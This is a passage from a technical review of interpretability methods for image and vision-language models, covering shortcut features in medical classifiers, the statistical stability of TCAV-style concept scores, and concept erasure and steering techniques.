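A model trained on X-rays can rely on differences between hospitals instead of signs of disease. Technicians often place a small metal marker on the patient to indicate left or right, for example, and the markers differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied X-rays from one hospital system where 34% showed pneumonia and another where about 1% did. Ranking the X-rays for pneumonia risk by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86. A network trained on both collections reached 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

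Janizek and colleagues consider the opposite case, a model that relies on the lungs and not on the marker. Suppose an analyst audits this model with X-rays from a hospital where the marker usually accompanies pneumonia. The model predicts pneumonia more often for X-rays with the marker because more of those patients have pneumonia. A correlational method would therefore rank the marker as important, even though adding or removing it would not change the model's predictions.

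They tested this on the artificial pictures by changing how often one feature appeared with each label. The table shows the share of pictures that contained each feature.

| Pictures | Reliable feature: positive | Reliable feature: negative | Spurious feature: positive | Spurious feature: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Probe set | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

During training, the spurious feature was evidence for "negative", so its score should be below zero, but in the probe set it usually appeared in positive pictures. Across 60 fine-tuned models (ten for each of the six pairs without position), VCR gave the spurious feature the right sign in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for the correlational method. Both methods were almost always right about the reliable feature.

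This is the best evidence for using gradients, but the scoring depends on each model having used the spurious feature. Janizek and colleagues counted a negative score as correct without using the measured effect of that feature in each model. The reliable feature predicted the training labels perfectly, so a model could have learned to ignore the spurious one, and then the correct score would have been close to zero.

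A small calculation shows when to expect VCR to work. Let $o$ be 1 if an X-ray shows the cloudy patches of pneumonia and $m$ be 1 if it shows the marker. Suppose half the probe images show pneumonia, and the marker appears on 80% of these and 20% of the others. If the model's output equals $o$, its correlation with the marker is 0.6.

Now suppose the activation contains both numbers, $(o, m)$. With a very small penalty, the regression finds the vector $(0, 1)$ for the marker, since $m$ predicts itself perfectly. The gradient of the output is $(1, 0)$, so the marker's sensitivity is correctly 0. The difference of means does worse. The average $o$ is 0.8 for X-rays with the marker and 0.2 for those without it, so the vector is $(0.6, 1)$, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.51 when scaled to length 1. In the earlier example with noise, the difference of means gave the right answer and the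 classifier direction did not, so neither method is always safer.

VCR can fail too if the model has dropped the marker before the layer under study, so that the activation contains only $o$. The regression then predicts the marker's scores from the patches, which are the best predictor available. As a result, the vectors for "marker" and "patches" point in the same direction and both get a sensitivity of 1, the same mistake as in the correlational method. This could easily happen at the last token of the prompt, where a model may keep little information besides what determines the answer. The test with the artificial pictures doesn't cover this case, because training encouraged the models to encode both features.

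A probe set in which the marker and the disease are unrelated would solve the problem for both methods, if the analyst knew which correlation to remove. *ICON decomposition* (2026) presents a later auditing method and tests for such false positives. It uses skin-cancer classifiers that rely to different degrees on an artificial object in the photographs, and varies how strongly concepts correlate with the diagnosis or with each other in the auditing data.

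### Ink on the skin

Janizek and colleagues then used VCR to investigate a strange result about GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) had asked it to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Adding example photographs with the correct diagnoses to the prompt made GPT-4o better on patients with dark skin and worse on patients with light skin. This happened whether the examples showed only dark skin, only light skin or both. The examples and the test photographs had the same share of malignant lesions, so different cancer rates could not explain the result.

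VCR needs gradients, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-4o. Janizek and colleagues therefore looked for an open model that behaved similarly and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. They ran VCR on it four times, for light and dark skin, each with and without example photographs in the prompt.

In three of the four cases, "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" or both significantly raised the probability of "malignant". The exception was light skin with example photographs. The photographs with the highest scores for these words showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. The ink is a shortcut, because it shows that a doctor was already suspicious. Someone who saw only the list of words could think the model had picked up on a medical sign, since purpura and petechiae are spots caused by bleeding under the skin.

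Janizek and colleagues therefore hypothesized that ink would make "malignant" more likely in the same three cases but not in the fourth. They used Google's Gemini 3 to generate pictures of light and dark skin, then drew four purple dots at random places on each. They compared the log-probability of "malignant" with and without the dots.

| Skin | Example photographs in the prompt | Ink-related word significant in VCR | Dots raised "malignant" |
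|---|---|---|---|
| Light | No | Yes | Yes |
| Light | Yes | No | No |
| Dark | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dark | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four predictions were correct, including the one that the dots would have no effect. This is stronger evidence than a single successful test, because a model that rated every purple dot as suspicious would have contradicted the prediction in the second row.

However, the generated pictures contained no lesions. Four dark dots on otherwise clear skin might look like moles, and no other colour of dot was tested, so the experiment shows that purple dots affect the answer but not that the model treats them as ink. Janizek and colleagues also measured only the log-probability of "malignant", not its difference from that of "benign".

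*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how surgical ink affects a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions before and after marking the skin. The classifier correctly recognised 84% of the harmless moles without ink but only 46% with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the photographs, the figure rose to 97%. Because the same lesions were photographed with and without ink, differences between patients can't explain the drop.

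It was already known that ink could mislead a skin classifier. VCR added the hypothesis that the effect depends on the prompt and on skin colour. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example photographs may contain different amounts of ink for different skin types, but they didn't test this, or whether ink causes the gap in performance. A model that stops using a shortcut on light skin might well become less accurate there, since the shortcut often gives the right answer. One could test whether ink causes the gap by removing it from the real photographs and seeing whether the gap between light and dark skin shrinks.

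### Faces, scalps and wires

VCR also ranks words that make an answer less likely. For OpenFlamingo-4B, the words that most lowered the probability of "malignant" included "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The photographs with the highest scores for the first three showed faces and necks, and those for "hair" mostly showed scalps. In both cases the model seemed to respond to the body part rather than the lesion.

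Janizek and colleagues tested this by comparing plain pictures of skin with pictures in which they had placed patches of skin on a face or a scalp. The probability of "malignant" was significantly lower with either background. According to their appendix, the synthetic skin had no lesions on it, although they describe the result as lower predictions for identical lesions. All the pictures showed light skin. The background affected the model's answer, but we don't know whether the effect is large enough to make the model miss a cancer on someone's face. A whole face also differs from a close-up of skin in many ways, and we can't tell from this test which of them lowered the probability.

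Janizek and colleagues also ran VCR on 400 chest X-rays, half of them normal, which OpenFlamingo had to classify as normal or abnormal. They used about 10,000 words and repeated the analysis 25 times with different splits of the images. One of the top words for "abnormal" was "wiring". The X-rays that scored highest for it showed pacemaker wires, heart monitor leads and other medical devices. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, since these devices show that doctors already thought the patient was ill. The finding is plausible, and TextCAVs had also detected devices in a classifier with a planted bias. But nobody tested whether adding or removing wires changed OpenFlamingo's answer, so there is less evidence for this shortcut than for ink.

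"Wiring" is a fairly good name for its vector, "hair" is too broad and "purpura/petechiae" is wrong. In each case, someone had to look at the top images to find out what the vector represented. Janizek and colleagues chose the top chest X-rays by their CLIP similarity to the word, not by their activations in OpenFlamingo, so OpenFlamingo's vector for "wiring" may represent something slightly different from what those images show.

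Janizek and colleagues describe VCR as a tool for generating hypotheses that people must then interpret and test, so they avoid the term "automatic interpretability". This seems right. A list of several significant words is short enough to check by hand, and testing even a badly named vector revealed a real effect of purple dots. But an analyst who reported the list without follow-up experiments would have wrongly told doctors that the model responds to bleeding under the skin.

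### Models that can only be reached through an API

The ink experiments don't show why GPT-4o behaves as it does. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct has a similar gap between light and dark skin, but two models can have the same gap for different reasons. For a commercial model, an analyst can use a correlational method such as MA-MONET, with the risks described above, or edit the images and compare the model's answers.

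Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, took the second approach with nine commercial models, including versions of Gemini 4 and GPT-6. They used an image-editing model to erase a lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel, and fill the gap with realistic tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. They then asked the same yes-or-no question about each version and computed

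$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{no finding} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{no finding} \mid \text{control edit})$$

where "no finding" also includes answers that refer the case to a doctor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that answers "no" whenever it detects signs of editing. A model whose answers depend entirely on the lesion scores 1.

The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They answered correctly on 83–89% of the original images with a lesion, but still reported it on 41–62% of the images from which it had been erased. Some erasures may have left traces, so Gurram and colleagues had specialists check a sample. On the 20 erasures the specialists accepted, the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time.

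The same design would improve the ink test. One could add purple dots next to a real lesion and, as a control, dots of the same size in the same places but in another colour. If only the purple dots made "malignant" more likely, the number of dark spots on the skin could not be the reason. This test would work for GPT-4o as well as OpenFlamingo because it requires only the model's answers. However, it would not have led anyone to consider ink in the first place, and testing edits for 20,000 words would be far too slow.

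## Why scores and rankings change when the analysis is repeated

A concept's score depends on which images the analyst uses, so Janizek and colleagues ran VCR on many resampled versions of their probe set. TCAV scores also vary, because the concept vector changes slightly when the concept images are contrasted with a new draw of random photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a TCAV score could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, so that a concept that seemed to favour the class no longer seems to matter.

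The linear classifier could also add randomness, since its training can start from random weights. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on a small network that predicts people's incomes from census data. The starting weights made almost no difference, so the choice of random examples was the main source of variation.

### How the noise shrinks with more random images

With the difference of means, we can calculate the effect of the draw exactly. If the concept images stay the same, so does their average, and only the average of the $N$ random images changes from run to run. The variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is $1/N$ times the variance of a single draw, so

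$$\text{Var}(v) = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{N}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the random images' activations, and its trace $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in an activation. Using ten times as many random images cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that vectors from logistic regression and SVMs also improve at this rate once $N$ is large enough.

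A photograph's sensitivity score is the dot product of its gradient $g$ and the concept vector. The gradient doesn't depend on the draw, so the variance of the score is $g^{\top}\Sigma g / N$, which also falls as $1/N$.

### When a small change flips a vote

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so a new draw of random images can change it a lot. If a new draw lowered all five sensitivities of concept A from the earlier example (0.9, 0.8, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01) by 0.03, A's score would drop from 0.8 to 0.4, below concept B's 0.6.

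When a sensitivity is close to zero, adding random images makes its sign more stable only slowly. Suppose that with 10 random images, the sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. An image with a true sensitivity of 0.01 is then almost as likely to get a negative estimate as a positive one. The analyst would need 4,000 random images to put the true value two standard deviations away from zero. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, both signs remain equally likely however many random images there are. Adding more zebra photographs doesn't solve the problem either, because they all share the same concept vector, so the sensitivities of many borderline photographs can change sign together.

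Wenkmann and Garreau measured the effect in their zebra experiment on CLIP. They varied the number of random images, $N$, from 10 to 300, computed 50 vectors for each $N$ and fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to the variances. Here $b$ is the variance that would remain with unlimited random images. At layer 4 of CLIP's image encoder, for example, the variance of the TCAV score with logistic regression was about $0.103/N + 0.0007$.

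The table uses their fitted curves to compare results from 10 random images with results from 300. It includes results for the image classifier ResNet-50. They give no fitted curve for the SVM's vectors in CLIP.

| Model and layer | Method | Vector's variance divided by | TCAV score's variance divided by | Standard deviation of TCAV score at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 4 | Logistic regression | 7.4 | 10 | 0.03 |
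| CLIP, layer 8 | Logistic regression | 6.2 | 9.4 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, layer 4 | SVM | – | 3.2 | 0.07 |
| CLIP, layer 8 | SVM | – | 2.1 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | SVM | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, layer 3 | SVM | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | Difference of means | 21 | 9.8 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, layer 3 | Difference of means | 30 | 17 | 0.02 |

If the variance were exactly proportional to $1/N$, it would fall by a factor of 30. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that in most settings the vector becomes stable while the TCAV score's variance levels off, and they attribute the leveling off largely to borderline images. The results for the difference of means fit this account best, since the vector improved about twice as much as the score. With logistic regression on CLIP, the score improved more than the vector. With the SVM on ResNet-50, the vector barely improved, so sign flips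 can't be the only reason the score barely improved too. The theory describes very large $N$, and Wenkmann and Garreau note that some settings converge slowly.

How reliably TCAV scores rank concepts depends heavily on the classifier used to find the concept vectors. Suppose two concepts' scores have independent errors. At layer 8 of CLIP with 300 random images, the scores would have to differ by 0.12 with logistic regression for the gap to equal two standard deviations. With an SVM, the default in the original TCAV code, they would have to differ by 0.39.

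For LLaVA-1.5, Wenkmann and Garreau took vectors from layers 7 and 15 of the vision encoder, again with images of stripes, zigzags and dots. They report that the variance of these vectors also fell roughly as $1/N$. They didn't test activations inside LLaVA's language model, where an analyst would look for the concepts behind a caption.

### A smooth vote instead of a yes or no

The α-TCAV method of Schnoor and colleagues makes the score less sensitive to borderline images by letting each image cast a partial vote:

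$$\text{TCAV}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S(x)\big)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the sensitivity score and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with $\Phi(0) = 0.5$, $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$ and $\Phi(2) \approx 0.98$. The number $\alpha$ sets how steeply the vote rises around zero. A very large $\alpha$ gives the ordinary TCAV score, and an $\alpha$ close to zero gives every concept a score near 0.5.

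With $\alpha = 10$, the same shift of −0.03 has a much smaller effect on concept A:

| Sensitivity | Ordinary vote | Smooth vote | Sensitivity after shift | Ordinary vote | Smooth vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.34 |
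| **Score** | **0.8** | **0.72** | | **0.4** | **0.65** |

Concept B has a smooth score of 0.66, so A still drops from first place to second. But the two scores are now close both before and after the shift, which is a sign that their order is unreliable. The smooth vote also counts every large sensitivity as 1, whether it is 0.8 or 3.0. It therefore still measures how consistently a concept raises the output and depends little on by how much.

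A single $\alpha$ for all images is hard to justify, because some sensitivities are noisier than others. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each image's sensitivity by $\tau(x)$, its standard deviation over repeated draws, and use the vote

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

With the difference of means, the analyst can estimate $\tau(x)$ without repeating the analysis. If $g$ is the image's gradient, their covariance formula gives

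$$\tau(x)^2 = \frac{\text{Var}_{\text{concept}}(g \cdot f)}{n_{\text{concept}}} + \frac{\text{Var}_{\text{random}}(g \cdot f)}{n_{\text{random}}}$$

where $f$ stands for the activations of the concept images or the random images, and each $n$ is the number of images in the group.

They recommend two values of $\kappa$ for different purposes. With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, assuming that all values were equally likely beforehand. In the example, if every $\tau$ were 0.1, this setting would correspond to $\alpha = 10$, and the sensitivity of 0.02 would have a 58% chance of being truly positive. Most words in a list of 20,000 probably have almost no effect on the output, so the assumption would make large sensitivities too likely and push these probabilities too far from 50%.

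The other value, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, imitates the usual practice of splitting the images into $s$ groups, computing a TCAV score from each and averaging the scores. For five groups, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The smooth score has the same expected value as this average, and its variance is no larger.

### The test on birds

Schnoor and colleagues tested both settings on an image classifier built on ResNet-18, using ten bird species and ten visual attributes. They drew 40, 160 or 400 images to make the vectors and repeated each draw 250 times. All the methods gave more stable scores with more images. The ordinary TCAV score varied most from draw to draw, and the smooth score with $\kappa = 0.5$ varied least, even less than the score averaged over five runs.

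They also checked whether the votes were right by comparing them with the signs of sensitivities from a reference vector made from separate images. They made this vector in two ways. The simpler version subtracts the average of all birds without the attribute from the average of all birds with it. If most of the birds with a red crown belong to one species, this vector partly represents the species. The balanced version takes the difference within each species and averages the results. Votes with $\kappa = 1$ agreed best with the simpler reference, while votes with $\kappa = 0.5$ generally agreed better with the balanced one.

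Some smooth class scores moved slightly further from the balanced reference as the number of images grew. Schnoor and colleagues explain that extra images reduced random noise but not the systematic difference between the two directions, so that difference became easier to see. Using more images can therefore make a concept analysis more repeatable without making it more accurate.

An appendix compares how the methods rank concepts. The ranking with $\kappa = 0.5$ was almost the same as the one from averaging five runs, and the ranking with $\kappa = 1$ was almost the same as the one from the ordinary TCAV score. Both rank correlations were close to 1. Switching to smooth votes therefore does little to reorder concepts whose scores are well separated. Because the comparison is between methods, it doesn't measure how often neighbouring concepts swap places when someone repeats the analysis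 with new images.

### One large run or several small ones

The two groups disagree about how to use a fixed number of images. Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs and averaged the TCAV scores. The average varied less with more, smaller runs. They therefore recommend several runs of modest size for TCAV scores and rankings, and a single large run only if the analyst needs the vector itself, for example to steer a model. In both cases, Schnoor and colleagues recommend making one vector from all the images and using smooth votes.

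Their formulas show how each choice affects a single image's vote. The table compares an image whose true sensitivity is zero with one whose true sensitivity is $2\tau$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation for a vector made from all the images.

| Method | Zero: mean vote | Zero: standard deviation | $2\tau$: mean vote | $2\tau$: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote, one vector | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
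| Ordinary votes, average of five runs | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Smooth vote, $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Smooth vote, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Averaging five runs makes the vote much less variable when the true sensitivity is zero. When the true sensitivity is $2\tau$, averaging makes the vote slightly more variable and moves it towards 0.5, because each run uses only a fifth of the images, so its concept vector is noisier and more often gives the sensitivity the wrong sign. The smooth vote with $\kappa = 0.5$ has the same mean as the average of five runs but varies less.

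For an image with zero sensitivity, the standard deviations of the votes don't depend on the number of images, even for the smooth votes. With more images, $\tau$ shrinks and the smooth vote becomes steeper, which cancels the benefit of the more precise vector. A fixed $\alpha$ would avoid this because the vote would settle at 0.5, but we could no longer interpret the vote as a probability.

The disagreement is partly about what makes a score good. Wenkmann and Garreau judge a score by how little it varies, whereas Schnoor and colleagues also count a bias towards 0.5 as an error. Wenkmann and Garreau also assume that a single run's TCAV score varies about as much in a small run as in a large one. This is reasonable when runs are large enough for the variance to have levelled off, but not when they are very small.

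Wenkmann and Garreau reuse the same concept images in every run and divide up only the random images, which are easy to replace. Schnoor and colleagues treat both kinds as random samples and divide up both. Dividing 30 photographs of stripes among five runs leaves only six for each, which makes splitting look worse. Reusing all 30 avoids this problem but hides a source of error, because all five runs share whatever is peculiar to those photographs. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau found that vectors also become more stable with more concept images.

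The guarantee for the smooth vote assumes normally distributed vectors with a known covariance, so it may not hold exactly when the analyst has to estimate the covariance. In the experiment on birds, which used estimates, the variance still fell as predicted. An analyst who can choose the score therefore has good reason to use one vector and smooth votes. For the ordinary TCAV score, averaging several runs is a sensible precaution if each run still has enough images for a decent vector.

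The choice hardly matters for the mean sensitivity. If each vector is a difference of means and the groups are the same size, the average of the five vectors is exactly the vector computed from all the images. Averaging the five mean sensitivities therefore gives the same result as a single run, as long as the vectors aren't rescaled first.

### What a significance test leaves open

Kim and colleagues test whether a concept's TCAV score differs from 0.5, and VCR tests whether its mean sensitivity differs from zero. Neither test compares concepts with each other, so the concepts in a ranked list can all be significant even if their order is not.

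Suppose the concepts ranked third and fourth have mean sensitivities of 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard error of 0.02. Both means are highly significant, at least 14 standard errors from zero. If their errors are independent, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.028, so the fourth concept could easily score higher in a repeat with new images. To make the difference significant at the usual 5% level, the analyst would need nearly eight times as many images.

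Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, show how to test the order of a ranking. Their method checks whether the top-ranked item scores significantly higher than all the others, then compares the second item with those below it, and so on until a check fails. They applied it to SHAP, which scores how much each input, such as a loan applicant's age, contributes to a prediction. SHAP scores are usually estimated by random sampling, so they also vary between runs. For a network that assessed credit risk from 20 inputs, in more than a quarter of cases the test could not confirm even the top-ranked input at the 5% level.

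This test assumes independent scores, so it doesn't directly apply to VCR's list. VCR computes every word's score from the same images, and similar words get similar scores. Errors that raise or lower two words' scores together don't affect their order, so the order of two related words may be more certain than their separate standard errors suggest. A simple alternative is to rank the concepts again in every bootstrap sample and count how often the concept originally ranked third scores higher than the one originally ranked fourth.

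More bootstrap samples don't make the scores themselves more certain. This point is a matter of reasoning, not a finding from any of these studies. A t-test on $R$ repeats divides the mean score by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{\psi}}{\text{SD}/\sqrt{R}}$$

where $\bar{\psi}$ is a word's mean score over the repeats and SD is the standard deviation between them. The analyst can make $t$ as large as desired by increasing $R$, without collecting a single new image.

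With the 25 repeats and roughly 10,000 words that Janizek and colleagues used for chest X-rays, a word passes the corrected test if its mean score is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation between repeats. With 100 repeats on the same 400 X-rays, 0.5 times would be enough, and with enough repeats almost every word would pass. But the standard deviation between repeats is a rough estimate of how much the score would change with a different set of 400 X-rays, so a score only half a standard deviation from zero could easily have the opposite sign in another set. "Wiring" may have passed by a wide margin, but the test result alone doesn't show that it did.

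Each of the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically use draws new random images, but the concept images and the photographs of the class stay the same. The p-value therefore doesn't reflect how much the score would change with other photographs of stripes or zebras.

Resampling one set of images also can't show whether the results would change with images from a different source. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept had low cosine similarity when they came from different image collections. A ranking of skin-lesion concepts could stay the same in 95% of bootstrap samples of one hospital's photographs and still change with photographs from another hospital.

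## Testing a concept by removing it or adding it

Repeating an analysis shows how stable a score is, but not whether the model would behave differently without the concept. To find that out, the analyst has to change the concept while holding everything else fixed, then measure the output.

Janizek and colleagues edited the image itself by drawing purple dots on pictures of skin. The model then processes an ordinary input, but the edit may change more than the concept. For example, a program that removes the grass behind a zebra may also change the lighting or blur the legs. Researchers can instead leave the image alone and edit an activation by erasing or adding a concept vector. Erasing a concept tests whether it is necessary for the output, while adding it tests whether it is sufficient. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) makes the same distinction for parts of a vision-language model,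 such as attention heads.

### Erasing a direction

The simplest way to erase a concept vector $v$ of length 1 from an activation $z$ is to subtract the activation's projection onto it:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

Erasing a concept subtracts the activation's component along the concept's vector $v$, so the dot product of the activation with $v$ becomes zero. Suppose "stripes" has the vector $(1, 0)$, "grass" has the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a photograph's activation is $(2, 1)$. Its dot product with each vector is 2. Erasing stripes leaves $(0, 1)$, whose dot product with the grass vector is only 0.8. If the model's output depended on grass alone, it would still change, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the model uses stripes.

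Canizales and colleagues propose a method called Ortho that avoids this side effect. It looks for the closest activation that has a dot product of zero with the erased concept and keeps its dot products with all the other concepts:

$$z' = z - C\,G^{+}(C^{\top}z - t), \qquad G = C^{\top}C$$

The columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, $t$ lists the desired dot products, and $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$, which equals the inverse if $G$ has one. In the example, Ortho gives $(0, 2.5)$. The dot product with grass is still 2, but only because the second number rose from 1 to 2.5.

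One can also remove the stripes concept by writing the activation as a weighted sum of concept vectors, here $1.25 \times (1, 0) + 1.25 \times (0.6, 0.8)$, and dropping the term for stripes. Ablating a latent of a sparse autoencoder works this way.

| Method | Activation | Dot product with stripes | Dot product with grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Projection | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
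| Ortho | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2 |
| Dropping the stripes term | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 |

If the network builds the activation as this sum, the last row is the activation the same photograph would produce without stripes. Its dot product with the stripes vector isn't zero because the grass vector points partly in the same direction. But, as with SpLiCE's weights, the sum depends on which other vectors are in the dictionary.

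### Explanations made of several concepts

Erasing one concept at a time can miss concepts that substitute for each other, so Canizales and colleagues define explanations as sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when the analyst erases every other concept in the vocabulary. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction when all other concepts remain. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it meets the same condition.

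A hypothetical classifier predicts "zebra" if it detects stripes, or if it detects both a mane and grass. For a photograph with all three, the abductive explanations are {stripes} and {mane, grass}, and the contrastive explanations are {stripes, mane} and {stripes, grass}. Erasing only the stripes does not change the prediction, even though stripes alone are enough for it.

Canizales and colleagues compared Ortho with two existing erasure methods. SpLiCE rebuilds the embedding without the concept's word. LEACE uses labelled images to find the smallest linear change that stops any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

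They tested zero-shot CLIP and two image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, on RIVAL10 (photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and EuroSAT (satellite images of ten types of land). The vocabularies had 150 to 300 words. For ResNet18 and VGG19, they used linear maps to take each activation into CLIP's space, erased concepts there and mapped the result back. They dropped SpLiCE for VGG19 because rebuilding the embedding often changed the prediction before they had erased anything.

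The researchers looked for explanations shared by a whole group of images, such as the trucks that ResNet18 failed to recognise. An image could have thousands of explanations, but a few explanations applied to many images. In each of the four groups they describe in most detail, at least one erasure method covered every image with five explanations or fewer. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more images than larger sets.

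However, the explanations depended heavily on the erasure method. For cars that ResNet18 recognised correctly, erasing the single word "civic" (presumably the Honda) changed the prediction on 88% of the images with LEACE and 47% with SpLiCE. With Ortho, the contrastive explanation that applied to the most images contained six concepts and covered only 19% of them. One likely reason is that Ortho is designed to preserve the dot products with similar words, such as "taxi", so plenty of evidence for a car remains.

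Some explanations made little sense. For 96% of the satellite images that VGG19 correctly classified as annual crops, keeping only the word "modest" preserved the prediction. Canizales and colleagues suggest that the linear map may be at fault in VGG19's case. The maps can also undo part of an erasure. In one check on ResNet18, the score for "horns", measured with a concept vector trained on example images, was 0.65 after a round trip through CLIP's space and 0.42 when "horns" was erased during the trip.

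Strictly, the concepts in an abductive explanation are enough only if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts one erases, but a vocabulary of 300 words has too many combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues check only the case where all the other concepts are erased, and assume that restoring a concept never turns the prediction away from the original class. When they tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the group of images. Contrastive explanations depend less on this assumption, because the analyst has seen the prediction change.

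### When erasing pixels and erasing vectors disagree

Canizales and colleagues also removed concepts from the images themselves. They took contrastive explanations such as {sea, freight} for ships and used an image generator to replace the water and the cargo. Erasing these concepts from the embedding had changed the prediction, but 96% of the edited images kept their original class. The embeddings of the edited images still had positive scores for the concepts that were no longer visible.

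They conclude that vision encoders infer concepts from context, so the embedding of a ship on grass still encodes the sea. This fits the finding of Kazmierczak and colleagues that CLIP scores a bird's wings almost equally highly whether or not they are visible. Another explanation is that the vectors for "sea" and "ship" overlap, as stripes and grass do in the example. Erasing "sea" would then remove part of "ship" and change the prediction, even if it did not depend on water. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, the edited images are better evidence than the erased embeddings of what happens when ships appear without water.

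### Tracing an answer back to visual concepts

A multimodal model's answer can depend on any of thousands of latents, so the analyst needs a way to choose which ones to ablate. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, present an interactive tool that uses attention to narrow them down. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on CLIP's image encoder. For each word in the output, the tool averages the attention from that word to each image patch over all layers and heads of the language model. It then scores latent $j$ by

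$$s_j = \sum_p a_p\, h_{pj}$$

where $a_p$ is the attention to patch $p$ and $h_{pj}$ is the latent's activation on that patch. Latents that are active where the model "looked" rise to the top of the list.

This score only suggests candidate latents. To test them, the user sets them to zero and runs the model again. Zeroing one latent often isn't enough, because the same concept can reappear through a related latent, so the tool groups latents whose scores follow a similar pattern across the output words. In a caption of an underwater scene, four such groups matched the four main topics. Zeroing a group removed its topic from the caption and left the other topics in place.

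Lim and colleagues used the tool on three answers from LLaVA-Next-8B:

- **A cup on a gloved hand.** The model answered that the cup was on a surface, although latents for gloves were active. When the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten", the answer was correct.
- **An elderly person standing with a walker.** The model answered "sitting". Latents for chairs, wheelchairs and sitting were active, and zeroing them changed the answer to "standing".
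- **A duck-rabbit illusion.** The model described a duck, although rabbit latents were also active. Zeroing the duck latents and raising the rabbit latents made it describe a rabbit.

The walker is the best example of an ablation that explains an error, because the latents suggest which things the model confused. But Lim and colleagues needed two rounds of removal to change the answer, and the question had only two options, so an edit that merely disrupted the model might also have changed "sitting" to "standing". They did not ablate any latents in the glove example, and the new question may have revealed the answer. Asking the same question about a cup on a table would have shown whether the model was still using the picture.

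### Comparing with a random edit

Ablating random latents is a simple check on such results. *MoGround* (2026) ran this check on questions that a vision-language model answered correctly from the image alone but wrongly once a caption was added. Removing the latents most associated with these errors corrected no more answers than removing random ones. Replacing the last token's whole activation with the one from the same question without the caption corrected 93.5% of the answers. Even an activation from a different question corrected 24.3%, so a corrected answer alone is weak evidence that an edit changed the right concept.

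The random edit should also be the same size as the real one. A random direction usually has a small dot product with the activation, so projecting it out changes very little and makes almost any real concept look important by comparison. Kousar and Zia (2026) solved this problem in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They replaced the output of one block of an image classifier with its average, then made a control edit by shuffling the resulting changes. The control has exactly the same length as the real edit but no longer matches what the block computed.

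In MambaVision-T, the real and shuffled edits reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount, differing by less than 0.05 percentage points on average. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real edit lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled control. Kousar and Zia ablated whole blocks, but the same control would work for concept vectors.

### Interpretable latents and steerable latents

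Steering goes in the other direction and makes a concept stronger. With a sparse autoencoder, one changes the score of latent $j$ from $c_j$ to $c_j'$ and moves the activation accordingly:

$$h' = h + (c_j' - c_j)\,d_j$$

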